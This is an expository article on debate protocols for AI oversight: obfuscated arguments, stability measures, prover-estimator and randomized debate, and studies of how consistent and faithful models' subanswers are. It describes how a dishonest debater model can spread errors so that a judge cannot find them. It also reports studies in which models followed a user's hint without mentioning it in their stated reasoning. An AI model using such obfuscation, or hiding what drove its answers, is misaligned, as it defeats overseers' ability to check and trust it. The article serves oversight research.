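Much of what a model learns may be of this kind. In the interview, Barnes gives the example of a rule of thumb that a model uses because it worked throughout training. To justify the rule in a debate, the model would have to give figures for how well the rule worked on each half of the training data and then defend each figure, but it almost certainly kept no record of them.

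*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post that follows up the paper, shows how bringing recursion back would shorten the argument. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps that it can judge for itself, and explaining each one to a person takes another 1,000. The full argument has a million steps. If Alice writes out only her own 1,000 and then expands the one that Bob disputes, she writes 2,000. But Bob has to choose among steps that no person has checked, and that he may not be able to check either. If one of them is wrong and neither debater knows which, the problem of obfuscated arguments returns, and Bob has to expand all 1,000. When Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras presented the protocol at a machine-learning conference in 2024, they listed obfuscated arguments under future work.

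### Planting problems with known answers

The 2024 post also explores a way to catch Alice claiming to know things she doesn't. In the factoring debate, Bob secretly picks two large primes and multiplies them. He then asks a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. Bob knows the answer because he chose the primes. If the copy wrongly says there is no such factor, Bob can show the factor to the judge and win.

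For this to work in general, Bob must be able to create a problem together with its solution, and Alice must be unable to distinguish it from the problems that really come up. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives two examples that show how a small change to the problem can stop Bob from meeting the first requirement. Both use a cryptographic hash function, which nobody can work backwards from output to input. If the problem is to find an input that produces a given output, Bob can easily plant one by picking an input, computing the output and showing Alice only the output. If the output is fixed in advance, he can't, because finding a suitable input is as hard as the problem he wants to plant.

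A reader raised the more basic objection that the copy of Alice could answer "I don't know". It might notice that it doesn't know the factors of Bob's number, while the original Alice might know the factors of hers. The researchers conceded the point. Repeated "I don't know" answers would count against Alice only if Bob's problems were known to be about as hard as the original ones, and the researchers didn't know how to state that assumption in a useful form. They had already moved on to another protocol, prover-estimator debate.

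Another reader suggested looking for limits on obfuscation. An error stays hidden only if it is spread thinly over many leaves. This is easy in factoring but may be hard in other subjects, where a lie soon contradicts something else the debater has said. The reply was that weaker forms of obfuscation are probably common. For example, if the question is which of many plans is best, Alice can give the best plan she has found so far while knowing that a longer search would find a better one. Bob can win most such cases by searching for longer. Factoring is unusual because partial progress is useless until the factor is found.

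A single wrong leaf can also overturn the conclusion in the factoring debate. Li and colleagues describe a more ordinary case, in which Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her claim and the majority decides. One bad paper among the 50 would reverse the result, so Bob has to check all of them. If Alice had needed to claim 66, she couldn't have won by hiding a single error.

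## How much error in the subanswers can a decomposition tolerate?

Alice's majority of 50 papers out of 99 would be reversed if even one of the 50 were bad. With 66 in favour, at least 17 would have to be bad to reverse the result. This tolerance for error can be measured precisely, and the newest debate protocols depend on that measure.

### Stability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the measure ρ (the Greek letter rho). Start with the correct subanswers and let errors creep in at random, so that each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε. The errors may be independent, or always occur together, or never occur together. The decomposition is *ρ-stable* if, for every ε and every such pattern of errors,

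P(the main answer changes) ≤ ρε.

A lower ρ means a more tolerant decomposition. Suppose the truck may cross because the original rating was 44 tonnes and there has been no cut, and each subanswer has a 1% chance of being wrong. In the worst case, the two errors never occur together and the verdict is wrong 2% of the time, so ρ is 2. If the correct subanswers are "30" and "cut", the verdict changes only when both are wrong. That happens at most 1% of the time, so ρ is 1.

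This definition comes from the version of the paper dated 23 July 2026. The first preprint, from 2025, defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error and have since joined the paper as authors. Summaries from 2025, including the announcement post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), therefore describe an earlier version of the protocol.

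### Computing ρ

Nobody can test every pattern of errors, but the smallest possible ρ is the solution of a standard kind of optimisation problem. Let f be the aggregation rule for a particular decomposition, and z the list of subanswers. Call a set B of subanswers a *sensitive block* if reversing all the answers in B, and no others, changes the output of f. Now give each sensitive block a weight w_B of zero or more, so that the blocks containing any one subanswer have a total weight of at most 1. The *fractional block sensitivity* of f at z is the largest total weight that this rule allows:

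fbs_z(f) = max Σ_B w_B, subject to Σ_{B∋i} w_B ≤ 1 for every subanswer i.

The weights describe the pattern of errors most likely to change the main answer. If, for each B, exactly the subanswers in B are wrong with probability ε·w_B, then no subanswer is wrong with probability above ε, and the main answer changes with probability ε·fbs_z(f). Conversely, dividing the probabilities in any pattern that stays within this limit by ε gives weights that obey the rule, so no such pattern is more likely to change the main answer. The smallest ρ for which the decomposition is stable is therefore the fractional block sensitivity at the correct subanswers.

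Because this is a linear program, it has a *dual*, a second problem with the same solution. The dual puts weights tᵢ on the subanswers instead:

fbs_z(f) = min Σᵢ tᵢ, subject to tᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ_{i∈B} tᵢ ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

We can think of each weight as the amount of inspection a subanswer receives. The constraint requires at least one unit of inspection, in total, across any set of subanswers whose errors could overturn the conclusion. The program finds the weights that meet this constraint with the least total inspection.

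With 50 of 99 papers in favour, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the total is 50. With 66 in favour, a sensitive block must contain at least 17 of them, so a weight of 1/17 on each is enough, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. As the number of papers grows with two thirds still in favour, the total approaches 4, because about a quarter of the favourable papers would have to change to reverse the answer.

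| Subanswers | What it takes to change the main answer | Fractional block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of papers in favour, majority decides | A quarter of the favourable papers | 4 |
| 50 of 99 papers in favour, majority decides | Any one of the 50 | 50 |
| q claims, all true and all needed | Any one of the q | q |
| "44 tonnes, not cut" | Either answer | 2 |
| "30 tonnes, cut" | Both answers | 1 |

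Sensitivity depends on the subanswers as well as the rule. It is 2 when the truck is allowed to cross, but 1 for all three combinations that forbid crossing. For "44, cut", only the answer about the cut matters, so that answer gets the whole error budget. The row for q claims restates Makinson's limit on conjunctions.

### An opponent who only has to be unsure

In the debates described so far, Bob has to find the wrong subanswer, and obfuscated arguments exploit the fact that he can't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give him an easier job. In *prover-estimator debate*, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator, who only says how likely things are:

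1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the question into subquestions.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of subanswers. Through the aggregation rule, these imply a new probability for the question that Alice has just split. If it has moved in the direction she predicted, she gains in proportion to the move, and if it has moved the other way, she loses.
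4. Alice picks one subquestion, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
5. At a leaf, the judge's answer takes the place of Bob's new probability.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, reaching 1 at the leaf. Alice also receives a small opening reward equal to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the probability Bob initially assigned to her answer.

Suppose the truck may cross, the tree has one step, and ρ is 2. If Bob says 100%, Alice receives only the opening reward of 1/4. If he dishonestly says 60%, the opening reward drops to 0.15, and Alice says that his figure is too low. He can then admit that both subanswers favour crossing, which raises the implied probability from 60% to 100% and gives her 0.2 at stakes of 1/2. Or he can keep his subanswers consistent with 60% by giving each favourable one a probability of 80% and saying that they are never both wrong. Alice then picks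 one of them, the judge confirms it, and she again gains 0.2, this time at stakes of 1. Her total is 0.35 in both cases, so Bob loses 0.1 more than if he had answered honestly.

The completeness guarantee generalises this example. If Alice can answer every subquestion and every step is ρ-stable, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. Stability means that if Bob is wrong about a question, he must either contradict himself or be wrong about one of its subquestions by at least 1/ρ times as much. Alice follows his largest error down the tree. The error can shrink by at most a factor of ρ at each step, and the stakes grow by the same factor.

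The soundness guarantee applies when Alice is dishonest. Suppose her answer needs ten claims to be true, exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives her answer a probability of 0% and each claim 90%. Alice has to pick a claim to dispute more or less at random. If she says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so she gains nothing on average. In the factoring debate, Bob could likewise spread his doubt over the intervals without knowing where the factor is.

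Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with comparable resources can hold her average reward to at most her rate of correct answers divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η. In the proof, Bob starts by treating all combinations of subanswers as equally likely. If any test based on Alice's own moves can distinguish his probabilities from the truth, he shifts them in the direction the test indicates, and he repeats this until no such test succeeds. The number of shifts is limited, so the resulting strategy is fairly small. Alice can no longer profit from predicting his errors, because he has already corrected the ones her moves could reveal.

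Nobody can carry out this construction, because every shift requires the true answers. It proves that a good strategy for Bob exists, but training has to find it some other way. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), discussed in a later section, reports that small models trained on the protocol did not show the predicted behaviour.

The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, and Bob's strategy may depend on Alice's. The size of Bob's strategy grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subquestions, because Bob has to track every combination of subanswers. For ten subquestions, that factor is about a billion. The theory therefore gives efficient strategies only for narrow trees, but arguments that pool a lot of evidence produce wide ones.

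### Why a fragile argument loses even when it is right

Now suppose that all ten of Alice's claims are true. Bob can give the same probabilities as before, 0% for her answer and 90% for each claim, and they are still consistent with one another. Alice says he is too low about one claim, and the judge confirms it. She gains only 0.1, because Bob has spread one large error over ten subanswers and she can expose only a tenth of it. With ρ set to 2, she would have received 0.25 from an honest Bob, so Bob does better by lying.

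Instability therefore weakens completeness but not soundness. A correct answer with a fragile argument can score too low to pass, but Bob's defence against a false answer doesn't depend on the argument being stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety. Alice needs only one stable decomposition, and training should push her to look for it, but there may be questions whose only feasible decompositions are unstable, and on those the overseer would miss correct answers that both debaters know.

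If Alice's average reward falls below the level the theory predicts for honest play, training hasn't succeeded. The overseer can detect this failure without knowing any of the correct answers.

### Letting chance pick the subquestion

In October 2026, Li and colleagues replaced Bob's probabilities with a random choice. Alice still loses at once if the aggregation rule doesn't turn her subanswers into her main answer. Bob then solves the dual program for her subanswers. If the total weight exceeds an agreed limit ρ, her argument is too sensitive and she loses. Otherwise he picks subquestion i with probability

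pᵢ = tᵢ / Σⱼ tⱼ,

and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way. At a leaf, the judge decides.

If Alice's main answer is wrong, she loses with probability at least ρ^−d. To prove this, take any question in the debate that she answered wrongly, and suppose she passes both checks. Let B be the set of her wrong subanswers.

B can't be empty, because if every subanswer were correct, the rule would have given the correct answer. Correcting every subanswer in B changes the rule's output from Alice's answer to the right one, so B is a sensitive block. The dual program requires the weights in B to add up to at least 1, while all the weights add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a wrong subanswer with probability at least 1/ρ. If he does, Alice is again defending a wrong answer, one level down, and the same reasoning applies. After d levels, the probability that she has already lost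 or faces the judge with a wrong leaf is at least (1/ρ)^d.

With 99 subquestions per step, three steps and a ρ of 4, the judge has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false main answer in each repetition, although the tree has 970,299 leaves. If Alice claims 66 of 99 at every step, a false main answer requires at least 17 wrong subanswers, each of which requires at least 17 more at the next step. At least 4,913 leaves must therefore be wrong, so the error can't be confined to one part of the tree. The judge decides one leaf per repetition and needs about 190 repetitions to catch her with 95% probability.

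Bob only has to understand the structure of the argument well enough to solve the program, which can have up to 2^q constraints for an arbitrary rule. He doesn't need to know which subanswer is wrong. The guarantee holds for each individual question, not just on average. Honesty is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

Alice can lose under this "tolerant" protocol even when her main answer is right. Suppose there is only one step and she has misjudged one of the 66 papers. The mistake doesn't change her conclusion, but she loses whenever Bob picks that paper. Catching a false answer with 95% probability takes 11 repetitions here, and she has about a 15% chance of losing at least one of them. An overseer who rejected answers after a single loss would therefore reject some correct ones. Counting losses would work better, because a false answer loses at least a quarter of the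 time and hers loses about one time in 66.

### Could another protocol do better?

The benefit disappears when ρ equals the width of the tree. The recipe for obfuscated arguments splits each claim into two that must both be true, so each step has a sensitivity of 2. If ρ is 2, Alice passes the stability check every time, but after twenty steps Bob's guaranteed chance of catching her is only about one in a million. If ρ is lower, the check rejects every argument of that form, including the true ones.

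Li and colleagues prove that this is close to the best possible. Suppose every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ when the subanswers are correct, and the checker has the whole tree, an honest Bob and unlimited conversation with Alice. If the checker consults human judgement m times, there is still a set of leaves where reversing the judgements would reverse the main answer but change the checker's chance of accepting it by at most m·ρ^−d. To be right at least 95% of the time with either set of judgements, the checker therefore needs at least 0.9·ρ^d consultations, which is at least 58 when ρ is 4 and there are three steps.

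The proof places the errors in the claims the checker is least likely to examine. For example, if a conclusion needs ten claims and a checker examines three, at least one claim has no more than a 30% chance of being examined, so a mistake in it would be missed at least 70% of the time. Li and colleagues show that a set of rarely examined claims exists at each step, and that the chances of examination multiply down the tree.

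The count includes Bob's predictions of human judgement as well as the judge's decisions. The limit therefore still applies to the doubly efficient protocol from the previous section. The judge decides only one step, but Bob has to go through all q^d leaves.

The result assumes that each leaf asks a different question and that human judgement can only be queried. Someone with a description of how a judge decides might be able to check many decisions at once, as classical proof systems do with the code of a program. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement. They leave open whether some weaker assumption about human judgement would help, or whether Bob could exploit the fact that Alice can't solve arbitrarily hard problems.

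### Tolerance without an opponent

A computation that tolerates errors in its subanswers may not need a debate. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate relies on two models of equal ability, one of which is truthful. They instead use a single untrusted model and require the computation to be robust. A computation that consults human judgement is *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the human answers change. If a changed answer alters which questions come next, the definition applies to the new sequence of questions.

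In one protocol, the model first commits to a complete list of questions and human answers, using a cryptographic method that prevents it from changing the list later. It then uses another cryptographic method to prove that these answers lead to the result it claims. The overseer picks entries at random and compares them with real human judgements. If the computation tolerates up to 5% wrong answers and the result is false, more than 5% of the entries must be wrong, so 59 random checks have at least a 95% chance of finding a wrong one.

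Robustness is a special case of low sensitivity in which every answer gets the same weight, so the sensitivity is at most 1/ε. Unequal weights can give a lower sensitivity. In the example with 66 of 99 papers, equal weights on all 99 add up to about 5.8, while Bob's add up to 3.9 because he ignores the papers that Alice says are against her.

The method also has the same limits as stability. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-model protocol of this kind works for every computation, because the overseer has to check every human answer when the output depends on all of them. Another result in their paper shows that a single query would be enough if the answers were values of a simple enough polynomial, but human judgement has no obvious structure of that kind.

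They also assume that the overseer can specify the computation but is too slow to run it. This assumption fits a long contract in which every passage needs the same check, but not a task that the overseer wouldn't know how to do, which they list as an open problem.

### Are real arguments stable?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small wherever people combine many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science and legal argument. Their example is a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. They also argue that stability is a natural requirement, because an argument made of imprecise human judgements shouldn't depend on every judgement being right. They give no measurements to support either point, and nobody seems to have computed ρ for a collection of real arguments.

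Mathematical proofs are clearly too sensitive to error. A proof with 1,000 necessary steps has a sensitivity of 1,000. Repeatedly splitting it in half doesn't help, because ten levels of splitting, each with a sensitivity of 2, multiply to 1,024. Extra support for each step doesn't help either. Suppose three records back each of the two bridge claims, and a majority of the three decides whether the claim holds. The argument then has six leaves and a sensitivity of 3. That is a smaller share of the leaves, but the sensitivity can never fall below 2 while both claims are necessary.

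Many safety claims have the same structure as proofs. The claim that engineers have dealt with all 40 hazards of a reactor is true only if 40 subclaims are true, so its sensitivity is at least 40. The claim that they have missed at least one has a sensitivity of 1 if it rests on a single missed hazard. Under these protocols, a correct "no" would therefore take much less work to defend than a correct "yes". This is the safer bias, but it may leave an overseer unable to approve anything complicated.

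Pooled evidence can be stable, but only if it clearly favours one side. Under a limit of 4, Alice needs at least 66 of the 99 papers, and with 65 she loses even if all 65 are sound. Questions with closely balanced evidence are unstable, and those are often the ones people want help with. Brown-Cohen and Irving also announced a proof that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible, but the corrected paper no longer contains it.

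Stability also protects only against errors in the subanswers. It doesn't help with selective publication, where the majority rule itself is at fault, or with a judge who makes the same mistake at every leaf. One reader of the 2025 post imagined judges who always find cheerful claims more probable, and pointed out that Alice chooses the claims. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big problem. It can spoil the answer even if someone works through the whole tree, so the problem arises before the choice of debate protocol matters. He added that "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work", and that organisations plan to use such methods to automate safety research.

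Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sorting claims by type, with a proof assistant checking the mathematics and debate handling the evidence. They call the idea that all relevant problems fit one type or the other an "optimistic hope". The honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out would be hard to assign to either type. They were written in ordinary language, which is too informal for a proof assistant, and some depended too heavily on single steps for a low ρ.

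### Does this change the outlook for obfuscated arguments?

Barnes raised the main objection in the comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She was impressed by the technical work, but she didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for decomposition-based methods. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading for its claim to *avoid* obfuscation. She had always seen the problem as one of completeness. An overseer can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty is telling obfuscated arguments apart from honest ones that look the same. In her view, the protocol didn't solve the examples from 2020.

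She also thought that the 2025 stability condition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs. The corrected definition is less strict and allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ at each step. But her point still holds, because for a claim that needs all its parts, ρ is the number of parts, and the protocol saves nothing compared with searching the whole tree.

Jacob Pfau, one of the researchers who replied, asked whether Barnes already knew that obfuscation threatens only completeness. He thought most people who had heard of the problem didn't, and that the result should significantly change their views. He has a point, because someone has to recognise suspicious arguments to ignore them, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's doubts automatically make them unprofitable, even if nobody recognises them. Irving said he agreed with Barnes, and the post says it doesn't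 resolve whether most questions have stable arguments.

Another reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes two similar models with access to the same knowledge, and that it fails if Alice is much stronger. The October 2026 protocol largely removes this worry, because Bob's random choice works against any Alice. But the newer work supports Barnes's main point. The protocol still rejects honest arguments that are too sensitive, and the lower bound shows that no protocol limited to querying human judgement can check them efficiently.

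Barnes suggested two reasons the problem might be manageable. First, it may be rare in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. She acknowledged that the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Second, a protocol could recognise when the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there was one. They would know this for the proof behind a primality test, but not for the intervals in the factoring debate. The lower bound doesn't rule out such a protocol, because it assumes the checker knows nothing about the leaves beyond what the queries reveal.

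Irving said that an honest argument must be stable and compact, and that Alice must know the answers to its subquestions. The last requirement prevents a trick in which someone rewrites a problem algebraically so that it has plenty of independent evidence, none of which Alice could evaluate. Asked a similar question, Barnes said that stability and compactness trade off against each other, and that how quickly the judge gains evidence about who is lying is what matters.

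They agreed that the next step is better experiments. Irving thought the studies since 2020 had been too small to detect obfuscation. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply, and a standard of getting the right answer very reliably instead of beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Pfau proposed asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with only the debaters able to see the proof. A dishonest debater could then offer a different but valid proof, and the honest one would have to argue about which proof a textbook author would find natural. Pfau said it was unclear what would count as independent evidence for that.

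## Do models' answers to subquestions behave as the criteria assume?

Whether a decomposition is sufficient depends on the questions and the background knowledge, not on which model answers them. But an overseer who uses a sufficient decomposition also relies on several properties of the model's answers.

| Assumption | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The subanswers are correct | The aggregation rule works from a wrong figure, such as an original rating of 44 tonnes when the register shows 30 |
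| They don't change with wording or irrelevant context | The judge checks one answer, but the tree uses another |
| They are consistent with one another | No possible world fits all of them, so they support no particular main answer |
| The main answer depends on them and nothing else | The judge can approve every subanswer without learning why the model gave its main answer |
| Errors don't repeat across subquestions | Extra subquestions and second opinions repeat a mistake instead of exposing it |

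Some protocols need fewer of these assumptions than others. In Li and colleagues' debate protocol, an agreed rule computes the main answer, so nothing else can influence that step, and stability allows for errors that occur together. Amplification needs more assumptions because a model may combine the subanswers, and the trained model answers the main question directly.

### Mistakes that grow with depth

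EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran an early test of factored cognition on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The model had to solve nested arithmetic problems one operation at a time. Given (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9, for example, it should write (2 + 4 × 8) × 9, then (2 + 32) × 9, then 34 × 9, and finally 306. The researchers compared this step-by-step method with asking for the result directly, and gave the model ten examples in both cases.

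| Depth of nesting | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, step by step | Incorrect steps | Responses in a broken format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 66% | 34% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 39% | 59% | 26% |
| 3 | 2% | 17% | 80% | 46% |

Writing out the steps helped at every depth. Padding the direct prompt with blank spaces to the same length made the results slightly worse, so extra processing time alone doesn't explain the benefit.

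If each added level had been as reliable as the first, step-by-step accuracy would have been about 44% at depth 2 and 29% at depth 3. Accuracy fell faster, and EleutherAI concluded that the steps had become too complex. Many of the broken responses had unbalanced brackets, which suggests that GPT-3 had trouble even copying a longer expression. The share of incorrect steps may overstate the problem if it includes steps that only carried an earlier mistake forward.

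Accuracy fell even faster when the problem branched. EleutherAI defined a series of functions, each using several copies of the one before, and had GPT-3 write the subquestions and combine the answers. GPT-3 was right 22% of the time at depth 1, 5.7% at depth 2 and 0.9% at depth 3. On multiple-choice word problems, worked examples didn't help, and GPT-3 stayed close to the 20% expected from guessing. Those problems often required a step that the worked examples didn't state, such as multiplying speed by time to get a distance.

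Current models would do the arithmetic easily, so these accuracy figures are only of historical interest. The effect of depth still appears in newer tests on chains of facts.

### The same question in a different context

A judge may check a subanswer in one conversation while the tree uses an answer from another. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) measured the effect of changing the context by adding an irrelevant sentence before a question. For example, they put "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" before a problem about visitor numbers at Buckingham Palace. They compared 30 answers with such additions to 30 without, using 16 models on six benchmarks and 10 more models on one of them.

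Even the strongest models changed some of their answers, but the answers that stayed the same were more likely to be right. On simple arithmetic problems, a randomly chosen correct answer was more stable than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92% of the time. Asking the same question repeatedly and measuring agreement ranked the correct answer higher 86% of the time, and asking the models how confident they were did little better than chance. On high-school statistics questions, the new stability measure ranked the correct answer higher only 60% of the time. An overseer could therefore use instability as a warning, but stability is weak evidence that a subanswer is correct.

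A model's answer to a subquestion can also change with the wording. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on questions about dates and historical events. For each question, they checked whether the model answered all the subquestions correctly, and then whether it still did when they asked about the same facts in several different wordings. Between 15% and 44% of the cases that passed the first check failed the second. A single correct subanswer therefore does not reliably predict what such a model will answer when the same fact comes up elsewhere in a tree.

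Larger models are more consistent when the wording stays the same. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) put 270 computer security questions to several models ten times each. GPT 5.5 answered 97.0% of them consistently, Gemini 3.1 94.4% and Claude 4.7 92.2%, by a lenient standard that required only that the ten answers support one another more than they conflicted. Asked whether HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol, makes a site safe, Claude answered in one run that it guarantees both encryption and a check of the site's domain name, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers had scored 9 or more for quality, so a judge who saw only one of them would have had little reason to object.

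### Answers that contradict one another

A model can also contradict itself across questions, even when the facts stay the same. In Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan's *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026), models read a short case file and answered roughly five related questions about it. For each question, they judged whether the file implied a statement, contradicted it, or left it open. In one case, a model said that two meetings could overlap and then that the room would never be over capacity, although the overlap would have put too many people in it.

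Salla and colleagues used a logic solver to check whether all of a model's answers could be true together with the case file. When DeepSeek-R1 answered directly, it got 80% of the individual answers right, but only 56% of its sets of answers were free of contradictions. Asking it to reason step by step raised these figures to 84% and 60%. The other four open models in the main comparison also had a gap between the two figures. The exact sizes of these gaps are less certain, because a second comparison in the paper gives DeepSeek-R1 starting figures of 68% and 62%.

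If the case file is consistent, a contradiction between subanswers means that at least one of them is wrong, so an overseer can detect an error without knowing the right answer. Salla and colleagues had the model restate each answer as a logical formula. A solver then identified any answers that conflicted, and the model revised one of them. With this method, 94% of DeepSeek-R1's sets of answers were free of contradictions.

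However, its accuracy on individual questions rose only to 85%, so many of the remaining mistakes were consistent with its other answers. Even if the wrong answers were concentrated in as few sets as possible, about 15% of sets would contain at least one. Only 6% of sets still contained a contradiction, so at least about 9% were consistent but included a wrong answer. In the bridge example, "44" and "not cut" are consistent even if the authority has cut the rating.

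### Right parts, wrong whole

A model can answer both parts of a question correctly and still get the combined question wrong. The share of cases in which this happens is called the *compositionality gap*. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured it on tasks such as giving the birth year of a book's author (from *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* to John Boyne to 1971) and giving the Spanish for an English word's opposite. The paper's wider comparison used four tasks with 100 examples each.

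| Model | Both parts right, combined answer wrong |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, a reasoning model | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 31% |

Researchers first described the gap in GPT-3 in 2022, and it persisted into 2025, though the reasoning models did better. These models are now more than a year old, and the prompts asked for very short answers, so the figures probably overstate the gap for a current model that can reason at length before answering.

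A right answer doesn't show that the model worked through the parts either. Khandelwal and Pavlick decoded the internal states of a small Llama model as it produced correct answers. The English opposite appeared partway through the computation when the model translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, but the director's name usually didn't appear when it gave the birth year of a film's director. Accuracy had little to do with whether the intermediate answer appeared. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found a model often retrieves the intermediate answer correctly but doesn't use it later in its computation.

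Yu and colleagues tested longer chains and counted a failure only when a model passed checks that it reliably knew the facts and could answer each subquestion, but still got the main question wrong. For questions that combined two facts, three models with almost equal knowledge failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the time. At a depth of six, every model that could be scored failed at least 67% of the time. Each figure is based on few cases, often fewer than 20.

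Difficulty also depended on the type of question. At depth 4, the same model failed on 5 of 13 questions that involved stepping forward through a series of events, and on 13 of 14 that involved putting events in order. A tree's width and depth are therefore a poor guide to how well a model will combine the answers.

The models also failed when they didn't have to remember anything. Yu and colleagues gave one of them invented facts about families, places and numbers, and it answered every subquestion correctly in 36 of 165 cases. They report that it got the main question wrong in 88.9% of those 36 cases. Their figures for the separate kinds of question add up to 28 failures, or 78%, which is still high.

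Letting the models write out their reasoning cut failures to between a third and a fifth of the earlier rate. This agrees with the EleutherAI result and suggests that much of the problem comes from having to answer immediately. It also means that a model's answer to a main question is safest when it comes after written subanswers, but the finished model in amplification need not write any before answering.

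### Does the model use its stated reasoning?

Writing the steps down makes a right answer more likely, but an overseer also wants the steps to be *faithful*, meaning that the answer really depends on them. The most direct test of decomposition on this point is Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues' *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). It compared three ways of getting a model to reason before answering:

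- **Chain of thought:** the model writes its reasoning step by step in ordinary prose.
- **Decomposition in one context:** it writes subquestions and answers them in a single response.
- **Decomposition in separate contexts:** it writes subquestions, answers each one without seeing the main question, and then answers the main question with the subanswers in front of it.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets. To test faithfulness, they cut the model's reasoning short, inserted a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there, or had the user suggest a wrong answer.

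| | Chain of thought | One context | Separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The model almost never mentioned the user's suggestion in its reasoning, even when it followed it, so a reader who checked only the written steps would have missed the real reason for the answer. Writing the reasoning as subquestions didn't prevent this, and decomposition in one context was the most affected of the three methods. Answering the subquestions in separate contexts cut the loss by more than half.

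The figures for inserted mistakes are harder to interpret because, as in the bridge example, changing a subanswer shouldn't always change the conclusion. One question was whether The Shins (1996) formed before Paramore (2004), and changing 1996 to 1998 leaves the answer as yes. In this test, a stable decomposition would look the same as one the model ignores. The model might also notice the mistake and correct it in the next step. The test with the user's suggestion doesn't have this problem, since the suggestion gave the model no good reason to change its answer.

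The researchers found another weakness when they read the responses. Sometimes the subanswers supported more than one choice, and the model picked the right one anyway without saying why. The subanswers weren't sufficient in those cases, so something else must have determined the model's choice.

### What separate contexts block and what they lose

Suppose a user asks whether the truck may cross the bridge and adds that the foreman thinks it will be fine. If the model answers "What was the original rating of the Mill Road bridge?" in a separate context, the foreman's opinion can't affect the subanswer. But if the next subquestion is "Has the authority cut it?", the model can't determine what "it" refers to without the rest of the conversation.

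Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw this happen. Their model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question, and when it got no useful answer, it sometimes repeated the subquestion instead of rewording it. This is probably partly why answering subquestions in separate contexts was 4 points less accurate than chain of thought, though it was still 2 points more accurate than answering directly after worked examples.

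Missing context can also lead to wrong answers that no one notices. If a subquestion refers only to "the rating", for example, the model may give the original figure when the person wanted the current one.

Whoever writes the subquestions can include the details that each one needs, but has also seen the foreman's opinion and may pass it on. For example, "Given that the foreman has approved the crossing, has the authority cut the rating?" makes sense by itself but still carries the bias. The model that combines the subanswers also sees the original question, and can discount any subanswers that don't fit the foreman's opinion. These two routes probably explain the 9-point loss that the user's suggestion still caused. An aggregation rule would close the second route, as would removing the foreman's opinion from the question before the final step.

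Separate contexts also make it harder to keep the subanswers consistent. Salla and colleagues' models answered each question without seeing their other answers, which is why the meetings overlapped in a room too small for them. Barnes and Christiano's solution for dependent claims was to make each answer conditional on the earlier ones, so the earlier answers must be in the context. The 2023 method partly allowed this, because a later subquestion could quote an earlier subanswer. Checking all the answers afterward with a solver can also find contradictions, without showing the model anything that might bias it.

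Which details to include therefore depends on the subquestion. Almost every subquestion should include the name of the bridge and the meaning of "rating", but none should include the foreman's opinion. It is harder to decide whether to include an inspection report, because it may contain both the date of a cut and an engineer's view of whether heavy trucks can cross.

### Reasoning in newer models

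Newer models still leave influences out of their stated reasoning, though less often in some settings. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. In another study, described in *Lie to Me* (2026), three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, but the study tested only one kind of hint on one benchmark.

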